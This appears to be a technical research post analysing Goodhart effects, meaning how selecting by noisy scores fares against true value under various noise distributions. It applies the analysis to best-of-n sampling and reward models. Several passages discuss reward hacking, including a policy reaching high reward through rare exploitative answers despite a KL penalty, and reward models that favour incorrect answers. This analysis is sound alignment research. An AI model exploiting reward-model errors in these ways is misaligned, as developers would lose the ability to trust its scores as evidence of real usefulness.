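When noise is independent of true value, selecting by score does no worse than selecting at random, because better proposals are always at least as likely to pass a cutoff. If the noise is unbiased but not independent, worse proposals can be more likely to pass, because the chance of passing depends on how often errors are very large rather than on their average.

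Thomas thought a theorem might be possible under the weaker assumption that errors are light-tailed at each level of true value. A reply under the same post offers a counterexample in which expected true value does not grow without limit. True value, V, is standard normal. Errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise.

As the score grows, expected true value approaches 1, not 0 as the reply states. At high scores, nearly every selected proposal has V between −1 and 1, because proposals outside that range need a true value of t or more. A proposal with V = 1 reaches a score of 10 with an error of 9, which is about 11 times as common as the error of 10 that a proposal with V = 0 needs. This advantage grows with the score. Expected true value is 0.56 at a score of 10 and 0.96 at a score of 100.

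The counterexample still holds, because if the errors were the same at every level of V, m(t) would be t/5, or 20 at a score of 100. Removing the errors from the best proposals makes selection worse, since those proposals no longer benefit from lucky errors.

With a limit of 1, selection is still better than random, but it becomes worse than random if the normal errors affect only proposals with V between −2 and −1. Expected true value then tends to −1, even though errors are unbiased and light-tailed at every level of V. So a theorem of the kind Thomas had in mind must also restrict how the spread of errors varies with true value.

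*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes a strategy that makes the outcome arbitrarily bad by giving worse proposals larger errors, which are equally likely to be positive or negative. For example, suppose true value is standard normal and reviewers rate every good proposal exactly right, but a bad proposal with true value −w gets an error of e^w or −e^w with equal probability.

To score 10 or more, a proposal needs either a true value of at least 10, or a lucky error and a true value below about −2.5. True values of at least 10 are so rare that they hardly matter. About one proposal in 350 passes, and those that pass have a mean true value of −2.8. At a cutoff of 100, the mean is −4.8, and it keeps falling roughly like −ln t as the cutoff t rises. According to the post, the strategy works for any distribution of V with a finite mean and no lower bound, if the errors grow fast enough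 as V falls.

The post leaves as an exercise whether this can happen when the variance of the errors is bounded at every level of V. It can, as a modified version of the example shows. A bad proposal now gets its error of ±e^w only with probability e^(−2w), and no error otherwise, so the errors have variance 1 for every bad proposal. Only about one proposal in 90,000 then scores 10 or more, but the mean true value of those proposals is still −2.7. At a cutoff of 100, it is again −4.8.

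Majka and El-Mhamdi study a related case in which errors are always positive, and hence biased. True value V is exponential with mean 1. Given V = v, the error exceeds x with probability

exp(−v·((x/η)^α − 1)) for x above η

Averaged over all proposals, the error has a Pareto distribution with minimum η and tail index α. As t grows, the expected true value tends to 0, the lowest possible value, at the rate (η/t)^α. If value and error were independent, it would return to its ordinary mean of 1.

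With η = 1, α = 2 and a cutoff of 100, a proposal with a true value of 0.0001 passes 37% of the time, but one with a true value of 0.001 passes about once in 22,000 times. Proposals that pass have a mean true value of about 0.0001. Raising α to 3 makes the error tail thinner but lowers this mean to about 0.000001. If true value and error were independent power laws, a thinner error tail could only improve the limit.

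## What selection gains and how a second score reveals the split

A funder with n proposals usually backs the one with the highest score. The share of the available value this captures is the expected true value of that proposal divided by the expected true value of the best proposal. As before, value and error are independent. The ratios and two-score formulas below were derived for this report and are not published theorems, except where a source is named.

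### The highest score and the highest true value

Let U_max be the highest of n scores and V_max the highest of n true values. If m(t) is close to rt at high scores, the winning proposal has an expected true value of about r·E[U_max]. The perfect judge's choice has an expected true value of E[V_max], so the funder captures the share

r · E[U_max] / E[V_max]

For normal pairs with mean 0, both maxima are on average the same number of standard deviations above the mean, so the captured share is k·σ_U/σ_V = √k for every n.

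When value and noise are both exponential with rate λ, E[V_max] is close to (ln n)/λ. A score exceeds t with probability (1 + λt)·e^(−λt), and the factor 1 + λt raises E[U_max] to about (ln n + ln ln n)/λ. The two maxima agree to leading order, so the captured share tends to 1/2. The share falls slowly, from 0.66 among 1,000 proposals to 0.60 among a million.

For Pareto pairs with a common index α above 1, the score has the tail constant c_V + c_X. The expected maximum of n draws grows in proportion to (tail constant × n)^(1/α), so E[U_max]/E[V_max] tends to (1/p)^(1/α), and the captured share tends to

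p · (1/p)^(1/α) = p^(1−1/α)

With an even split, the limits are:

| Pair | Recovered fraction | Captured share | Chance that the winner is the best proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The captured share can exceed the recovered fraction because its denominator is usually smaller. The recovered fraction divides the winner's true value by the winner's score, while the captured share divides it by the highest true value among the candidates.

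In a Pareto pair, the winner is the proposal with the largest of the n true values and n errors. With probability p, that largest number is a true value, and the funder gets the best proposal. Because its true value also exceeds every error, it is higher than the best of n true values usually is, by a factor of (1/p)^(1/α), or 1.41 for α = 2 and p = 1/2.

When the recovered fraction is 0.20, the normal pair and the Pareto pair with α = 2 both have a captured share of 0.45. With very many proposals, the funder in the normal case nearly always gets one about 45% as good as the best, while the funder in the Pareto case gets the best one a fifth of the time.

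As the number of proposals n grows, the captured share tends to 1 when true value has the heavier tail, and usually to 0 when the noise does. The fall to 0 can be slow. With tail indices of 2.5 for true value and 2 for noise, the winner's expected true value grows like n^0.25 and the best true value like n^0.4, so the captured share roughly halves with each hundredfold increase in n.

### Best of n when true value has a ceiling

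AI developers use the same procedure and call it best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. True value is often bounded in this setting, for example when an answer is either correct or incorrect.

Let M(q) be the expected true value of an answer whose score lies at quantile q, so that M(0.99) describes answers that outscore 99% of the others. The winner's quantile is the largest of n uniform draws and has density n·q^(n−1). Its expected true value is therefore

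∫ M(q)·n·q^(n−1) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this known formula, which depends on the scores only through their ranks and puts nearly half of its weight above the 99th percentile when n is 64. The paper proves that as n grows, the winner's expected true value changes direction no more often than M does. More sampling can therefore lower that value only if M falls somewhere.

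For bounded true value and independent noise, exponential and heavier tails give the same limits as before, while with normal noise the winner's true value rises to its maximum. With power-law noise the winner's true value eventually falls back to the average, and Gui and colleagues calculate where the decline starts. If half of all answers are correct and the noise follows Student's t distribution, the winner's true value peaks at 5 answers for a tail index of 1, 11 for an index of 3, and between 22 and 24 for an index of 5. In simulations with an index of 30, it was still highest at 512 answers, the largest number they tried.

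No test on a limited number of answers can rule out a decline in true value when more answers are sampled. If a fraction η of answers receives an error from a heavier-tailed source, the expected true value of the highest-scoring of n answers changes by at most nη times the range of true values. A developer who tests 100 answers per question will therefore hardly notice a source that affects one answer in 100,000, but that source still determines the limit as n grows.

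### What one set of scores leaves open

A funder cannot calculate the recovered fraction from the scores alone. For a Pareto pair, the tail of the scores gives α and the sum c_V + c_X, but p depends on how that sum is split between c_V and c_X. For a normal pair, the scores give only the sum σ_V² + σ_X².

More data of the same kind doesn't help determine the recovered fraction, because swapping the distributions of V and X leaves the distribution of the score unchanged but turns a fraction of r into 1 − r. For example, if one of them is exponential with rate 1 and the other with rate 0.5, the fraction is 0 or 1 depending on which is the error, but the score has the same distribution in both cases. If the score's distribution is infinitely divisible, it is compatible with every fraction between 0 and 1.

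*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the tail of the scores to decide how far to trust the top answer. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the paper converts each score U to 1/(1 − U) and applies the Hill estimator, a standard estimate of how heavy a power-law tail is, to the highest converted values for each question. The estimate describes value and error together.

Gui and colleagues tested whether another statistic computed from scores alone, the spread of the upper tail, could identify the cases where sampling fewer answers improved results on held-out data. It ranked a true case above a false one 36% of the time, with a 95% interval from 13% to 59%, so it did no better than guessing. A statistic that also used the correctness of the top-scoring answers ranked the cases correctly 98% of the time, and ordinary ranking accuracy, measured over all answers, did so 97% of the time.

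### A second score with fresh noise

Suppose a second reviewer rates the same proposals, with errors that average zero and are independent of both the true value and the first reviewer's errors. Write U₁ = V + X₁ and U₂ = V + X₂. Among proposals that the first reviewer rated t, the second reviewer's errors cancel on average, so

E[U₂ | U₁ = t] = m(t)

The funder can therefore measure m(t) directly by sending the top proposals out for a second review and averaging the new ratings. This works for any tails, as long as the averages exist. The spread of the new ratings also shows how the high scores split between signal and noise. If signal and noise are both normal, the new ratings cluster around kt, while if both are Pareto, some are near t and the rest are ordinary.

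Two scores per proposal even determine the whole distribution of true value, if the first score's characteristic function φ_U has no zeros. By independence, the average of i·U₂·e^(isU₁) equals φ_V′(s)·φ_X(s). Dividing this average by φ_U(s) = φ_V(s)·φ_X(s) gives the derivative of ln φ_V, which determines φ_V. Econometricians call this result Kotlarski's lemma.

For normal pairs, one number is enough. If the reviewers are equally accurate, k is the correlation between their ratings, as with parallel forms of a test. Otherwise, the first reviewer's k is the slope of the line that predicts the second rating from the first.

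For Pareto pairs, the funder can count instead of averaging. A proposal that passed a high cutoff t on its true value will almost certainly pass again, because its true value usually exceeds t by a wide margin. A proposal that passed on an error would need a second enormous error. Therefore

P(U₂ > t | U₁ > t) → p

The second reviewer doesn't need to be as accurate as the first, because any independent error becomes small compared with t. If 100 proposals pass the first review and p is 0.2, the estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

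Counting misleads when the tails are thinner. For three pairs in which value and error have the same distribution, and hence a recovered fraction of one half, the chance of passing the same cutoff twice is:

| Pair | Cutoff that 1 proposal in 1,000 passes | Cutoff that 1 in a million passes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Exponential | 20% | 11% | 0 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 48% | 50% | 50% |

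In the normal pair, a proposal that scored t has a true value near t/2, so a second score above t requires another large error. A low pass rate on the second review therefore does not mean the first review selected worthless proposals.

Both methods fail if the reviewers share errors. When an optimistic tone impresses both of them equally, the funder cannot distinguish its effect from true value. Let c_S be the tail constant of the shared error and c_X that of each reviewer's separate error. The chance of passing twice then tends to

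(c_V + c_S) / (c_V + c_S + c_X)

although the recovered fraction has only c_V in the numerator. A second opinion from someone with the same habits can therefore make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

### The tail dependence coefficient

The limit p has a published counterpart in the statistics of extreme financial returns. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* (Malevergne and Sornette, 2002) models a stock's return as β times the market's return plus independent noise. When β = 1, the market's return corresponds to the true value and the stock's return to the score.

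Their tail dependence coefficient is the chance that one variable is in its top fraction ε given that the other is in its own top fraction ε, as ε tends to 0. For a funder, it is the share of the top-scoring proposals that also rank equally high by true value. In the notation used here, their formula for β = 1 is

∫ g(x) dx, with x running from max(1, l) upwards

where l is the limiting ratio of a high quantile of U to the same quantile of V, and g(x) is the limit of t·f_V(tx)/P(V > t).

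For a Pareto pair, g(x) = α·x^(−α−1) and l = (1/p)^(1/α), so the integral is l^(−α) = p. The recovered fraction, the chance of passing twice, and the overlap between the best-scoring and the truly best proposals are therefore all the same number.

*Hedging Extreme Co-Movements* (2002) states that for the coefficient to be positive, the common factor must have a regularly varying tail and the noise must not have a fatter one. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* (2002) likewise concludes that the coefficient is zero, whatever the noise, if the factor is rapidly varying, meaning that its tail falls faster than any power.

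That conclusion holds for normal pairs and for equal-rate exponential pairs, but not in general. Suppose true value is exponential with rate 1 and the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The cutoff for the top fraction ε by score is then only 1/2 above the cutoff by true value. A proposal in the top fraction by true value exceeds the true-value cutoff by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1, so it often clears the score cutoff too. The coefficient is 62% rather than zero, and it approaches 100% as the noise shrinks.

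Even where the coefficient is correct, it measures the recovered fraction only for power laws. For a normal pair it is zero however close k is to 1, because proposals just above a very high cutoff by score are rarely just above the same cutoff by true value.

### When both scores equal t

Now suppose that both reviewers happen to give a proposal the same very high rating t. If their errors have the same distribution, the density of V is proportional to

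f_V(v)·f_X(t − v)²

so the second rating squares the error factor.

Squaring a normal density halves its variance, so σ_X²/2 replaces σ_X² in the formula for k, and the fraction rises from k to 2k/(1 + k). For example, 0.50 becomes 0.67 and 0.20 becomes 0.33. The improvement is the same at every score.

When true value and error are both exponential with rate λ, the density of true value v given two ratings of t is proportional to e^(−λv)·e^(−2λ(t−v)), and therefore to e^(λv), between 0 and t. True value was uniform on this interval after one rating, but after two it is concentrated near the upper end, with a mean close to t − 1/λ. At λ = 1, a second rating of 10 raises expected true value from 5 to 9. In general, j equal ratings act like a single rating whose errors have rate jλ_X, so recovery becomes full once jλ_X exceeds λ_V. If errors are typically three times as large as true values,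 two agreeing reviewers are too few for full recovery, but four are enough.

A second score makes the most difference for Pareto pairs. Two scores near t can come from a single large true value, but error alone can produce them only if two independent errors are both about size t. The odds in favour of true value therefore grow like t^(α+1), and the expected error approaches a constant. With α = 2 and errors twice as large as true values, a single rating of 100 is almost all error about four times in five. After a second rating of 100, the chance that the ratings are almost all error falls to about 1 in 12,000.

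| Pair | Expected true value after one score of t | After two scores of t |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 | kt | t·2k/(1 + k) |
| Exponential, equal rates | t/2 | about t − 1/λ |
| Pareto, equal indices | about pt | t minus a constant |

The reviewers will often disagree, and the right way to combine their ratings also depends on the tails. For normal errors of equal variance, the funder should average the two ratings. If value and error are exponential with the same rate λ, the true value cannot exceed the lower rating s, and its expected value is about s − 1/λ however high the other rating is. With λ = 1, a proposal rated 20 and 8 has an expected true value of about 7.

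### What researchers have measured in AI reward models

During training, developers usually penalize a language model for drifting from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed under the original model. A model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence, without being more useful, by giving an answer with an enormous reward on rare occasions.

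*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe form of this problem, because the winner's reward grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ) if the reward tail is no heavier than e^(−t^θ). But this bound limits only how fast the score can grow, and much of the score can still be error. For stretched exponentials with θ = 1/2 and errors twice as large as true values, the winner's true value still returns to the average as n grows.

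Whether the problem arises in practice depends on the reward model. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that Llama 7B-chat had generated. They compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions on probability plots and applied the Hill estimator.

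Pythia's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for generated text both looked roughly normal. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail. Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token sequences with high rewards. The best sequence was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

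Kwa and colleagues measured only the total reward and inferred that the error was probably light-tailed too. This inference holds if error is independent of true value, because a heavy upper tail in the error would then make the total heavy-tailed as well. But they suspect that error depends on true value, which would explain how true reward could fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments even if the errors were light-tailed.

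Measurements from 2026 use far more answers and label each one as correct or incorrect, which in effect gives a second score without error. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored a collection of 10,000 answers per problem with six reward models and compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers.

In all 18 combinations of reward model and dataset in their summary, correct answers had the higher average score. In 16 of the 18, incorrect answers had the larger variance. If true value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the spread of the errors therefore depends on true value. Were both groups normal, the group with the larger variance would supply the highest scores, and the accuracy of best-of-n would eventually fall to zero. Yano and colleagues estimate that the incorrect answers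 catch up at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong.

On a set of school mathematics problems, the reward model RAMO's pooled scores had a mean of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49 for correct answers, and a mean of −4 and a variance of 1.4 for incorrect ones. These figures give an n* of about 22. They probably exaggerate the danger, because both groups have longer lower tails than upper tails here, and a long lower tail raises the variance without producing high scores. Skywork's 1.7B reward model also gave incorrect answers the larger variance on all three datasets, yet its overall accuracy rose from 33% with 32 answers to 37% with 8,192. On the subset of problems where more sampling did harm, its accuracy fell from 16% to 4%.

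Gui and colleagues used correctness labels to estimate M(q) itself. For 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question, they compared the accuracy of the top-scoring eighth of answers with the average. The top eighth did worse than average in six of the 65 combinations, all on a set of Python programming problems. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points.

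Independent noise cannot make selection above a cutoff worse than random, so the programming failures are evidence that the noise depends on true value, not that it has heavy tails. They also show that a reward model's average quality is a poor predictor of its behaviour on a particular task, since the same 13 models had no such failure on the other four tasks.

None of these measurements separates the tail of true value from the tail of error. Kwa and colleagues and *Best-of-Tails* describe the tail of their sum. Yano and colleagues come closest, but their true value is correctness, which takes only two values and so has no tail to compare with the error's. A direct test would need a quality with no obvious ceiling, such as the speed of a program or the profit from a trading strategy, and two scores for each item with independent errors. Two reward models trained on the same human preferences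 would not qualify, because they are likely to share their largest errors.
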